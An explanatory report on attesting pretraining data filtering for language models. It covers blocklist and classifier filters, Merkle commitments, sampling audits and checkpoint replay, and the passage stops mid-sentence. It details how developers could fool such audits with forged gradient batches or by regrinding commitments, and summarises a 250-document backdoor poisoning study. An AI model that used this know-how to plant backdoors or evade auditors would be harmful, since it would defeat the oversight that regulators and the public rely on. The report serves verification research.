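# Cryptographic and hardware attestation of training data filtering

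## Data filtering and what a proof of it must show

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a corpus of documents through the model. The corpus holds hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages, code and scientific papers. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. Later stages add specialised data and train the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

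Some training documents contain knowledge that a developer would rather its model lacked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on virology papers, which might give better help with harmful work in biology. Data filtering removes such documents before pretraining. It appeals most to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A few hundred steps of further training can undo a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but a model that never read the documents has much less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) and Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) both found that filtered models knew less of the removed material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared filters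 for weapons-relevant text among its priorities.

Outsiders mostly have only the developer's word that training data was filtered. Attestation of data filtering aims to give them better evidence. Proposed methods include published hashes of the corpus, audits of training records, zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about its inputs), processors that sign statements about the code they run, and statistical tests on the finished model. What each method must show depends on how the filter works and where the developer's account of it could be wrong.

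### How a two-stage filter works

O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, described their filter in unusual detail. It targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge", facts about dual-use biology that researchers use as stand-ins for truly dangerous ones. The pretraining corpus held 409,935,485 English web documents. Running a neural network over all of them takes a lot of compute, so the pipeline starts with a simpler test and runs the network only on the documents that fail it.

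The first stage, which takes little compute, is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The researchers had a language model extract specialist vocabulary from 15,231 papers on the target subjects, then confirm that each term on its own pointed to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on those subjects. The filter then runs a plain string search on every document. Documents with fewer than two listed terms go straight into the training corpus, and 91.58% of documents did. The other 8.42%, about 34.5 million documents, went on to the second stage.

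The classifier at this stage is ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained further on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads a document in chunks and gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the target material. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the pipeline drops the whole document, so even a low score can be enough to remove it.

The classifier's threshold has a large effect on how much data is removed. On the smaller, more specialised mixture used at the end of the training run, the classifier removed 4.96% of documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. Two developers could both truthfully report a "blocklist followed by a classifier" and end up with quite different corpora. A declared filter, meaning the procedure a developer says it used, therefore has to include the blocklist, the classifier's weights and the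 threshold, or there is nothing definite to verify.

The second stage, a classifier, recovers harmless documents that the blocklist flags. In tests the blocklist flagged about 98% of the documents it should have (its recall), but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were correct, depending on the test set. The classifier returns much of the harmless biology text to the corpus but also lets some additional hazardous text through. A developer that prefers to err on the safe side can leave the classifier out and drop everything the blocklist flags, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their "strong" filter. Even the version that used the most computation, including the work of building the classifier, took only 0.83% as much as training.

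A hypothetical developer has a raw corpus of 400 million documents, about as many as in *Deep Ignorance*, and spends $100 million on its training run. That is far more than the $476,000 computing contract that covered all of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs. A filter like theirs would send about 34 million documents to the classifier. If filtering made up the same share of the cost as it did for them, it would add roughly $830,000 to the bill.

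### What an unchecked claim looks like

Several leading developers mentioned pretraining filters in 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues complained that none gave precise details of what it had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. More recently, Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and wrote in the introduction to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that "Pretraining filtered harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information). A reader worried about weapons could easily assume that "harmful content" includes information about making them.

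The report's section on safety filtering is narrower. It lists duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" material, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future. The natural reading is that Beam's filter did not target text about biological weapons. The section also gives no threshold, error rate or share of documents removed. None of this implies bad faith by Reflection, but the wording gives an outsider nothing to test.

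Reflection's engineers had built much of what a test would need. Before the first training step, they froze the whole pretraining sequence in exact order, with every span of tokens traced to its source document. A separate job then checked the sources and the proportions of the mixture. But the company ran this check itself, and the description of it mentions no published value that an outsider could later compare the data against.

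*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that readers must take model cards, the fact sheets that accompany published models, at face value because nothing prevents the publisher from lying. One search of arXiv and one of the general web, in October 2026, found no developer that had published a verifiable proof of its filter, though the searches were narrow and could have missed one. Still, the June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* places zero-knowledge proofs of training at the stage of formal definitions and prototypes. One of the more closely related systems it covers proves that a decision tree, a far simpler kind of model, was trained under fairness constraints.

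### Five claims in a chain

An outsider who wants to rely on the claim "We removed hazardous documents from the training data" for a particular model needs five statements to be true, any of which can be false even if the other four are true.

1. The filter processed every document of the raw corpus. Large corpora arrive through several channels; Reflection, for instance, handled web pages, source code and PDF files separately. A developer that ran its filter over the web pages and forgot the PDFs would miss the scientific papers, plausibly the richest source of hazardous biology.

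2. The filter's output is the committed corpus, the one that the developer has fixed by publishing a short value computed from it. Honest developers add documents after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps in one mixture with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared. Had they drawn the replacements from an unfiltered pool, the published value would describe a corpus that the filter never produced.

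3. The run used that corpus and nothing else. Reflection has a procedure for changing the rest of the data sequence while a run is under way, and after pretraining it put Beam through another 950 billion tokens of "midtraining", the bulk of it on new data. Reflection describes all this openly. A less open developer could bring in undeclared data, text used in the run but missing from the report, at either point.

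4. The model in use comes from that run. The developer might prove everything about one model and serve another, or continue training the attested one on unfiltered text. Even an honest lineage can be long: Reflection trained two specialised versions of Beam after pretraining and then merged their abilities into the model it released.

5. The filter removes what it is meant to remove. A blocklist of English terms will pass over the same virology in Chinese. The many languages of internet text, and the fact that harm depends on context, both appear among the difficulties in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

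The first four claims are that the filter ran and that its result reached the model. A record or proof can in principle show whether these events happened. Claim 5 is about the filter's quality, and only measurement can support it. For example, a developer could prove the first four claims for a filter that removes only documents containing the word *zyxt*, even if it caught none of the content it was meant to remove.

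### Prover, verifier and commitment

Work on these problems uses terms from cryptography. The prover is the party making a claim, here the developer, and the verifier is the party checking it, which could be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or another government. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, framed the problem in these terms and assumed that the prover trusts the verifier with its data and weights. Many developers would be reluctant to share that much, because a corpus is a trade secret and a list of the documents a filter removed would direct people to the material the filter was meant to keep from them.

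A commitment goes some way around the difficulty. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, a change of one comma gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same output. In the scheme in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), the prover picks a random number *r*, attaches it to the data *x*, and publishes

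C = SHA-256(*x*, *r*).

The prover can later reveal *x* and *r*, and the verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with C. The commitment is binding because the prover cannot produce different data that gives the same C. It is also hiding because the hash includes *r*. If the hash covered only *x*, an outsider could hash a guess at the data and check for a match. For a corpus of 400 million documents, the prover would use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the documents into one.

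A commitment fixes what the prover hashed and, if it carries a reliable date, when. It does not show that the hashed documents passed through a filter or that any model was trained on them. The scheme secures the integrity of records but does not prove that the training computation was correct. A developer could commit to a clean corpus in January and train on the raw one in February, and the hash would still verify.

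### Soundness, and the weakest check

Choi and colleagues define a proof by two conditions. The verifier should accept an honest account of training with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δs are far below one half. The second condition, soundness, must hold against any feasible attack by the prover. The first allows for some failures by honest provers, because tiny variations in hardware prevent two runs of the same training program from ending in exactly the same weights. A check that demanded a perfect match would therefore reject everyone. Choi and colleagues do not claim to meet their own definition, and offer their methods as heuristics that make cheating harder.

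Suppose a verifier runs one check on each of claims 1 to 4 and requires all four to pass. A prover who has broken one claim needs to fool only the check on that claim. If three of the checks let a cheat through once in a million attempts and the fourth does so once in ten, a cheat can break the claim behind the fourth check and succeed once in ten attempts. False alarms add up across the checks. Four independent checks that each reject an honest prover 1% of the time will together reject about 4% of honest provers. The checks also have to refer to the same objects. If the corpus in the proof for claim 2 and the corpus in the proof for claim 3 have different hashes, the prover has proved the two claims about different corpora.

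A protocol can also have a low δ₂ because it counts only large differences from the true dataset as false. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than repeating the whole run is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs in only a few documents, so they concentrate on lies about a substantial fraction. Hazardous text is a small fraction of training data. The specialist collection that O'Brien and colleagues used to develop their filter has 24,453 papers, or 0.006% of a corpus of 400 million documents.

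### Three kinds of prover

How strong a check needs to be depends on the developer being checked. The mildest case is an honest developer that makes mistakes. A job crashes and skips a batch of files, or someone adds a late dataset and forgets to record it. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out that competitive pressure and the experimental nature of the work push even well-meaning developers to under-report what went into a model. Almost any systematic record helps against honest mistakes, because nobody is trying to get around it.

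A second kind of prover lies when it expects to get away with it. Cryptographers call this a covert adversary, and it is the opponent whom Choi and colleagues mainly have in mind. Its reasoning fits in one line. If the lie brings a gain G when it succeeds and a loss L when the verifier catches it, and the verifier catches it with probability *p*, lying pays only if

*p* < G / (G + L).

If exposure would force the imaginary developer to scrap its $100 million training run, and its only gain from skipping the filter is the $830,000 saved, a check that catches it 1% of the time is enough to deter it. A stronger motive for skipping the filter is that filters also remove harmless science, which might make the model worse at medicine or chemistry. If the unfiltered model is worth an extra $100 million, the check has to catch the developer half the time.

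The third kind of prover spends heavily to deceive. An example is a state that has signed a treaty and values the hidden capability at $10 billion. By the same formula, it would lie unless the odds of detection passed 99%, and it would also try to lower those odds. Earlier research on proving that a developer had trained a model at all considered only forgers who use less computation than the original run. That makes sense for exposing a thief who wants to claim someone else's model cheaply. But a developer concealing its training data may be willing to spend another $100 million on a forged record, so Choi and colleagues define the problem against every computationally feasible attack.

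Such a prover also owns the building that houses the chips. The page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on verifiable AI development, lists hardware that signs statements about the code it runs as one approach. According to the page, the verifier must trust the chip's maker and its handling of the keys, and current implementations typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

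## Committing to a training corpus and auditing it by random samples

A developer can hash a training corpus before training starts without special chips, so nobody has to trust a chipmaker. An auditor can later check individual documents against the published hash. Many of the more ambitious schemes for verifying a training run begin with the same step. How much an audit can find depends on what goes into the hash and when the developer publishes it.

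### Building the tree

The usual construction is a Merkle tree. For a corpus of eight documents, d₀ to d₇, the developer hashes each document to get eight values called leaves. It joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair to get four values, then repeats the process to get two values and finally one. The developer publishes this last value, called the Merkle root.

Suppose an auditor asks whether d₅ is in the corpus. The developer hands over d₅ and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: the leaf of d₄, the value above d₆ and d₇, and the value above d₀ to d₃. The auditor hashes d₅, hashes the result together with the leaf of d₄, and repeats this step with the other two hashes in turn. If the final value equals the published root, d₅ was in the corpus when the developer built the tree. The developer could forge a proof for a document outside the corpus only by finding two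 inputs with the same hash.

An inclusion proof contains one hash for each level of the tree below the root. A corpus of 400 million documents needs 29 levels, because 28 levels hold only 268 million documents and 29 hold 537 million. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a proof takes 928 bytes, and doubling the corpus would add 32 more. The developer also has to store the tree, which has about 800 million hashes and takes about 25.6 gigabytes, a small amount compared with the text.

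*PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for markets in training data, puts one tag in front of every leaf and a different tag in front of every higher value before hashing them. Without the tags, someone could pass off the two hashes under a value, 64 bytes in all, as a document with a slightly shorter proof. Both *PrivaDE* and *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training runs, hash each document's position together with its text. The root then fixes the order of the documents as well as their contents, which matters because training on the same documents in a different order produces different weights.

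In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each leaf covers a training record, its source, its licence and a hash that describes its preprocessing. A developer with a declared filter could also include the filter's version and the document's score, so that an auditor who opened the leaf could rerun the filter and compare scores. The leaf's hash does not guarantee that these entries are true, but it stops the developer from revising them after an auditor questions them.

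### Showing that a document is absent

Auditing a filter more naturally means checking that a particular document is missing. With an ordinary Merkle tree, the developer can prove this only by opening every leaf. The developer can build a second tree whose leaves are the document hashes in numerical order. Suppose two neighbouring leaves are 42 and 58 (real hashes run to 78 digits). To show that a document with hash 50 is absent, the developer opens both leaves and shows that they are adjacent, so there is no leaf between them that could be 50. The two inclusion proofs together take 1,856 bytes.

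The argument fails if the list is out of order, because a dishonest developer could have put 50 at the far end. An auditor can rule this out by requesting all 400 million leaf hashes (12.8 gigabytes), checking their order and recomputing the root. The auditor can then look up any document directly, so only people without the full list need the short proofs.

Sorting also conflicts with secrecy. An inclusion proof reveals the hash of a neighbouring document, so each leaf needs a secret random number to stop outsiders from checking guesses against that hash. But the auditor then cannot work out where a given document would sit in the sorted list. One remedy is for the developer to fix a single secret key for the whole tree in advance and share it only with the auditor.

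Absence proofs suit cases where the auditor already has a list of documents to check for. Proofs for all 24,453 papers in O'Brien and colleagues' specialist collection would take up about 45 megabytes and, because they involve no sampling, would have no margin of error.

The answer would cover only exact copies, though. The same paper can appear online as a PDF, an HTML page, a preprint with different page numbers and a repost with advertising in the middle, each with its own hash. A developer could truthfully prove that the listed file was absent while the corpus contained the other three versions.

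*MerkleSpeech* (2026), a scheme for tracing recorded speech, addresses the same weakness. A re-encoded recording sounds the same but has a new file hash, so the scheme cuts each recording into chunks and puts a fingerprint of how each chunk sounds into the Merkle tree. Text has rough equivalents, such as fingerprints built from overlapping short runs of words. They catch light edits, but they produce some false matches and give a weaker guarantee, since a cheater may be able to construct two texts with the same fingerprint. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses two hashes for each batch of training data, a cryptographically secure one and a fast rolling hash that lets a verifier check fragments. A rolling hash slides along a text and quickly updates its value at each step, so it can find a hazardous paragraph inside a longer document, though it would miss a paraphrase of that paragraph.

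Honest parties can also get different hashes from the same document. Programs that extract text from PDFs handle hyphens and columns differently, and operating systems mark the end of a line differently. *OVIG* therefore builds its trees over a "canonical serialization", one fixed way of writing the data out as bytes. For a training corpus, the developer would have to publish the text encoding, the rules for spaces and line breaks, and the version of the extraction program. The auditor also needs the program that splits text into tokens, because the model processes tokens and training code often packs several short documents into one sequence.

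### When the developer must publish

The developer has to publish the root before training starts. Otherwise it could finish the run, study the weights, and then assemble a clean dataset that seemed to explain them. Choi and colleagues also derive the run's random seed from the hashes of the data, so a changed dataset would imply a different run. In *OVIG*, the owner publishes the roots of the dataset and the initial model, along with the number of training steps, before the provider begins. The provider and a committee of checkers can then each work out which batch belongs to which step.

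In *OVIG*, the owner has good reason to publish an honest root because it is trying to catch a provider who cuts corners. A developer attesting its own filter is both owner and provider, so the root's date has to be established by an outside record, such as a public ledger, a newspaper notice or a regulator's receipt.

It helps to commit to more than the data at the same time. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes publishing a single hash that covers the model's architecture, the dataset root and the initial weights. An extended version of the hash also covers the developer's claims about the run, including a hash of the data filter. With the filter committed in this way, the developer could not later show an auditor a stricter one.

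The auditor must draw the random sample after the developer publishes the commitment. If the developer knew in advance which documents the auditor would open, it could clean only those, build the tree and pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues follow this order in the opening proof of a run, where the auditor names random positions in the dataset only after the commitment is public.

### How many documents to open

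A developer that wants its filter audited can publish one root for the raw corpus and another for the filtered corpus. The auditor draws documents at random from the raw corpus and runs the declared filter on each. A document that passes should have an inclusion proof in the filtered corpus, and one that fails should have an absence proof. This check would turn up a batch of files that the filter skipped. The auditor then draws from the filtered corpus, where every document should pass the filter and appear in the raw corpus. This second check would turn up unfiltered replacements that someone added later.

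Some mismatches have harmless causes. Developers also remove duplicates, so a document can pass the filter and still be missing from the corpus. The developer has to declare such steps in advance. A classifier's scores may also shift slightly between processors. With the threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used, a document that scored 0.0104 in the original run could score above the threshold in the audit. A sensible rule would ignore mismatches in a narrow band around the threshold.

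The number of draws depends on how rare the violations are. Suppose a share *f* of the documents breaks the rule. One random draw misses them all with probability 1 − *f*. If the draws are independent, *k* of them all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the auditor catches at least one violation with probability

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

Setting P to 99% and solving for *k* gives *k* = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *f*), which is close to 4.6 / *f* for small *f*. The table applies this to a corpus of 400 million documents. Its last column assumes that a person spends one minute on each document.

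| Documents that break the rule | Share of corpus | Samples for 99% | Size of inclusion proofs | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000,000 | 1% | 460 | 0.4 MB | 8 hours |
| 40,000 | 0.01% | 46,000 | 43 MB | 770 hours |
| 24,453 | 0.006% | 75,000 | 70 MB | 1,260 hours |
| 250 | 0.00006% | 7.3 million | 6.8 GB | 122,000 hours |

The figure of 460 is well known from research on cloud storage. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes how a client can check that a remote server still holds its files without downloading them. If the server has corrupted 1% of a file's blocks, checking 460 random blocks will reveal it more than 99% of the time. The number of checks depends on the share of bad blocks, not the size of the file. Detecting a 1% violation therefore takes the same 460 samples in a corpus of 400 thousand documents as in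 one of 400 million. But if the number of bad documents stays at 250 while the corpus grows, the sample has to grow with the corpus.

After 460 clean draws, an auditor can say with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of the documents break the rule, but nearly four million could still break it. Confidence rises quickly with more samples. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sample 4,605 entries when they check a matrix computation, which reduces the chance of missing a 1% deviation to about one in 10²⁰. However, the same number of draws would detect a 0.01% deviation only 37% of the time.

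The table's reading times apply only if people check the documents, and re-running a filter is far cheaper. If filtering the whole corpus cost the hypothetical developer $830,000, an auditor could look for 250 unfiltered documents by re-running the filter on 7.3 million documents for about $15,000, provided the developer lets it process almost 2% of the corpus. However, re-running the filter won't catch hazardous documents that it failed to recognise the first time. If the auditor uses another test that recognises only a proportion *r* of violations, *f* in the formula becomes *rf*, so a test that recognises half of them requires twice the sample.

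Deterring a developer from including bad documents takes fewer samples than proving the corpus is clean. If 250 of 400 million documents are bad, 16,000 random draws have about a 1% chance of exposing at least one, which is enough to deter a developer that would give up at that level of risk.

These numbers assume that an auditor or some other outside source picks the random positions. Some cryptographic protocols instead compute the positions from the commitment itself, so anyone can repeat the check later. Small samples are then unsafe, because a developer can keep changing the corpus until it passes. A developer whose corpus would fail 99 audits out of 100 could change one character in a junk document, recompute the 29 hashes above it, and look at the new sample. It would find a root with a clean sample after about 100 attempts on average. The chance of drawing a clean sample from such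 a corpus must therefore be small enough to make retrying impractical. For a chance of one in 2¹²⁸, a common standard in cryptography, detecting a 1% violation takes a sample of about 8,800 documents.

### When 250 documents matter

An auditor should care about 250 documents in 400 million if they can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which so few are enough to plant a backdoor, which makes a model write normally until a trigger phrase appears in a prompt and then produce gibberish. They pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens.

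The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks on large models impractical.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and did not check whether they survive the safety training that follows pretraining. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Their largest training set held 260 billion tokens, while leading developers now train on trillions.

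A model probably also needs far more than 250 documents to acquire hazardous knowledge such as skill in virology, though the poisoning experiments did not test this. The 250 poisoned documents all teach one association between a phrase and a behaviour, and the clean data hardly ever contradicts it because the phrase is so rare. Skill in virology consists of many facts and techniques, most of which appear only a few times across thousands of papers. A single dangerous protocol copied into the corpus several hundred times might be closer to the poisoning case.

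So an auditor of a biology filter can probably tolerate a few hundred stray papers, and 46,000 or 75,000 samples may be a reasonable target. A few hundred poisoned documents would be too many for an auditor worried about backdoors, and auditing the filter would not catch them, because gibberish after a trigger phrase contains no biology and the declared filter would correctly let it through.

### Looking where violations are likely

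Auditors can concentrate their samples on the documents most likely to be bad. A blocklist like O'Brien and colleagues' would flag about 34 million documents in the hypothetical corpus. If all 250 bad documents are among them, the auditor needs about 620,000 samples from the flagged part, a twelfth of the earlier number. If a more precise search narrowed the flagged set to 100,000 documents and still caught all 250, about 1,800 samples would be enough.

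The saving depends on the search finding the harmful documents. If the developer draws up the list of suspects, it can leave some out, so the auditor has to search the whole committed corpus or test the part that the developer labelled harmless. Opening 46,000 random documents from that part and finding none mislabelled would show with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of its documents are mislabelled. A search also misses harmful text that it isn't designed to detect, such as lightly encoded text.

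The developer may also plan around the audit. Ateniese and colleagues assume that the audit strategy is fixed and public, and that the attacker uses it to choose which blocks to delete. They defend against small corruptions with an error-correcting code, which stores redundant data so that the client can repair minor damage. Damage too large to repair is large enough for random checks to find. This defence doesn't work for a training corpus, because nothing repairs a model that has already been trained on a document that should have been filtered out. An auditor can at least keep part of its search strategy secret and reserve some of the budget for uniform draws.

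Targeted audits also require access to the corpus, which may be private. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside protected hardware and can open any file in a private corpus. The developer signs a hash of the corpus beforehand, and the auditor checks each file it opens against that hash. The outside verifier sends questions and gets back only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". The developer caps the number of questions and the number of file requests per question, which keeps a verifier from extracting the corpus one answer at a time but also limits *k*. If the caps allowed 20 questions with 50 files each, the auditor could open 1,000 files, enough to detect violations that make up about 0.5% of the corpus by random draws. It could detect much rarer violations only if it knew where to look.

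### What a root does not establish

The root binds the trainer only to the dataset it hashed, which may not be the one used in training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* therefore overstates the guarantee when it concludes that the root "cryptographically binds the trainer to the exact dataset used". Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more careful about their own scheme, describing the published hash, taken alone, as "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work". Showing that the training run used the hashed dataset takes further evidence, such as saved checkpoints, a log of each training step or a proof of the computation.

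*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) describes the same gap in its proposal for a public trust that would collect training data and license it to developers. The trust would know exactly what data it had supplied, which is as good as a perfect commitment, but it would still have to verify what the developer trained on and which model the developer deployed.

Another weakness of a developer's own root is that the audit covers only what the developer chose to include in the raw corpus. If it never hashed a folder of scientific PDFs, every sampled document will still pass the audit, and increasing *k* will not help because the missing files cannot be drawn. An auditor can check part of the corpus against public sources, for instance by asking for inclusion proofs for random pages from a web archive that the developer says it used in full. Private and licensed collections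 have no such public reference. Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, the trust would assemble the corpus and, where possible, separate out the data it judged a safety risk. The developer's account of its raw corpus would then matter much less, but the public would have to rely on the trust's filter instead.

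## Checking a claimed dataset against saved checkpoints

Training programs regularly save checkpoints, which are full copies of the model's weights, so that a long run can recover from a crash. A verifier who has two successive checkpoints, and the documents the developer says it used between them, can repeat that stretch of training and see whether it leads from the first checkpoint to the second. A match supports claim 3, that the run used the committed corpus and nothing else, though researchers have disagreed since 2021 about how much support it gives.

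### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed replaying parts of a training run to settle disputes over who owns a model. The real trainer can produce a record of the training, which a thief who copied the final weights would not have. The scheme also lets a company that pays others to train its model check that they did the work.

It relies on the way neural networks learn. At each step the training program takes a small batch of data and computes the gradient, which shows how the model's error on that batch changes with each weight. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

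*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − *η* · *g*(*W*ₜ, *B*ₜ).

Here *B*ₜ is the batch, *g* is the gradient averaged over it, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Anyone who has *W*ₜ, the batch and the settings can compute *W*ₜ₊₁.

The prover logs the weights every *k* steps, along with the settings, the contents of each batch and a hash of those contents. If the dataset is private, the prover can publish only the hashes and hand over the data when the verifier asks for it. The verifier loads a recorded checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps and accepts the segment if the result is within distance *δ* of the next recorded checkpoint.

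The verifier also has to check where the run began. Otherwise a prover could present someone else's finished model as a random starting point and add a few honest training steps. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test of whether the initial weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. In their experiments with image classifiers, weights stopped passing the test after an average of seven training steps for a small network and one for a larger one. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Without it, a developer could hide training on unfiltered data by starting from a model already trained on the unfiltered corpus and accurately recording all later training.

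Replaying every segment would take as much computation as the original training. Jia and colleagues suggested that the verifier replay only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, since genuine training steps tend to be small and a faked record probably contains some large jumps.

### Why the comparison needs a tolerance

Two training runs usually don't match exactly because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Software for graphics processors (GPUs) often runs a quick speed test just before a calculation to pick the fastest order of operations, so the order can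 change between runs on the same machine.

The differences are tiny, but they accumulate because each step builds on the last. Jia and colleagues measured how far a replay ended from the recorded weights and divided this by the distance between two models trained separately from different random starts. For the smaller image classifier, the ratio was about 0.001 after a single step and about 0.96 after the full run of 78,000 steps, so the full replay ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. The verifier therefore has to replay short segments, each from a recorded checkpoint. The tolerance *δ* must be larger than the noise that builds up over one segment and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

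Jia and colleagues argued that a forger would need at least as much computation as the honest trainer. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues published a counter-example, a record that took less computation than honest training and supported the false claim "I trained this model". Its checkpoints were so close together that the differences between them fell within the tolerance.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this forgery worked only against a careless verifier. Zhang and colleagues had allowed the prover to choose 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%. When Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the forgery failed on one of the image datasets. But they also found more general weaknesses. Noise varies during training, so a fixed tolerance is too loose at some steps. And a prover who knows that the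 verifier will replay the largest changes can make those genuine and fake the others.

They found a partial fix, a tolerance that shrinks as the weight change gets smaller. It blocked every forgery known at the time, but they could not prove that it would block future ones. They also found no way to choose a sample of steps that, if valid, would guarantee that all the others were valid. They concluded that a provably robust version requires a better theory of how neural networks train.

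Even if proof-of-learning had not been broken, it would have offered limited help with verifying filtering, because it guards only against forgers who want to avoid doing the training computation. A developer that trained on hazardous documents already has the real checkpoints and only needs to lie about which documents it used.

### Forged datasets

The gradient is an average over the batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same mean as 1 and 5. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a company could use this to fake proof that it had deleted someone's data from a model. The company keeps the real checkpoints and, for every batch that contained the person's record, looks for a batch without it that moves the weights in almost the same way. If it finds them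 all, its log supports the false claim that the model never saw that person's data, even though the model has not changed.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a complete sequence of checkpoints cannot formally prove that certain data were absent from training. In their view, an auditor can only check that the company followed a procedure that excludes the data. The same limit would apply to confirming a filter from checkpoints alone, since the claim that a model never read certain documents is the same kind of claim as that it never saw a particular person's data.

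Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, tested the idea on one record at a time. For at least 98.8% of the training images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in a set of small photographs, they could produce a training log that omitted the image. The exceptions were outliers, images unlike the rest of the data, which had no good substitutes. Hazardous documents may well be outliers in a corpus of ordinary web pages, especially a protocol that appears almost nowhere else. That would help the verifier, but experiments on small images can't establish whether the same pattern holds for such documents.

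The forged batches still have to pass the replay. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors from forgeries with the errors from honest replays. The table gives the paper's measurements of the errors from honest replays for a small digit classifier with a batch size of 100. In deterministic mode, the software always performs its operations in the same order.

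| Conditions of the replay | Largest difference in weights |
|---|---|
| Same GPU, deterministic mode | 0 |
| Same GPU, normal mode | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Different GPU model, normal mode | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Different GPU model, deterministic mode | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Normal mode, bfloat16 (a number format with fewer digits) | about 10⁻⁵ |

When Suliman and colleagues replaced whole batches, existing forgery methods left errors at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error, or about 100 times larger with bfloat16. A verifier who had measured the noise beforehand would detect these forgeries. The verifier needs to know which hardware the developer used, because one who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing on a single GPU could reject an honest developer who had trained on another. Suliman and colleagues attribute a stricter position to Baluta and colleagues, who would tolerate no error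 at all. This is possible when the verifier has the original hardware, software and random seeds, but verifiers often lack them.

Forgery was harder to spot when only one example in the batch had to change, because the other examples dominate the average. With bfloat16 and one replaced example in 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. The forger's success also depended on how well the model already handled the example. Early in training, when the example still strongly affected the weights, the forger could rarely find a good substitute.

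These conditions resemble the training of large language models, which usually uses bfloat16 or a similar format and very large batches. A document of 1,000 tokens is only about 0.2% of the batch that Choi and colleagues used in the experiments described below. The largest network that Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million weights, so their reassuring result may not carry over. However, a developer hiding 24,453 papers would have to forge thousands of batches and make each one look like noise.

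### A seed computed from the documents

Choi and colleagues shifted the question from who trained a model to what data produced it, and called the problem proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the ordered dataset, settings and checkpoints. The verifier must be able to tell when the checkpoints did not come from training on the declared data, a requirement they call faithfulness. They also require uniqueness, meaning that the developer cannot find another dataset that would produce the same final weights through honest training. Without uniqueness, a developer could declare its finished model to be the random starting point and submit a transcript with no training.

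To get uniqueness, Choi and colleagues take away the developer's freedom to choose the initial weights and the order of the documents. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes end to end with a number *r* of its own choice, and hashes the result:

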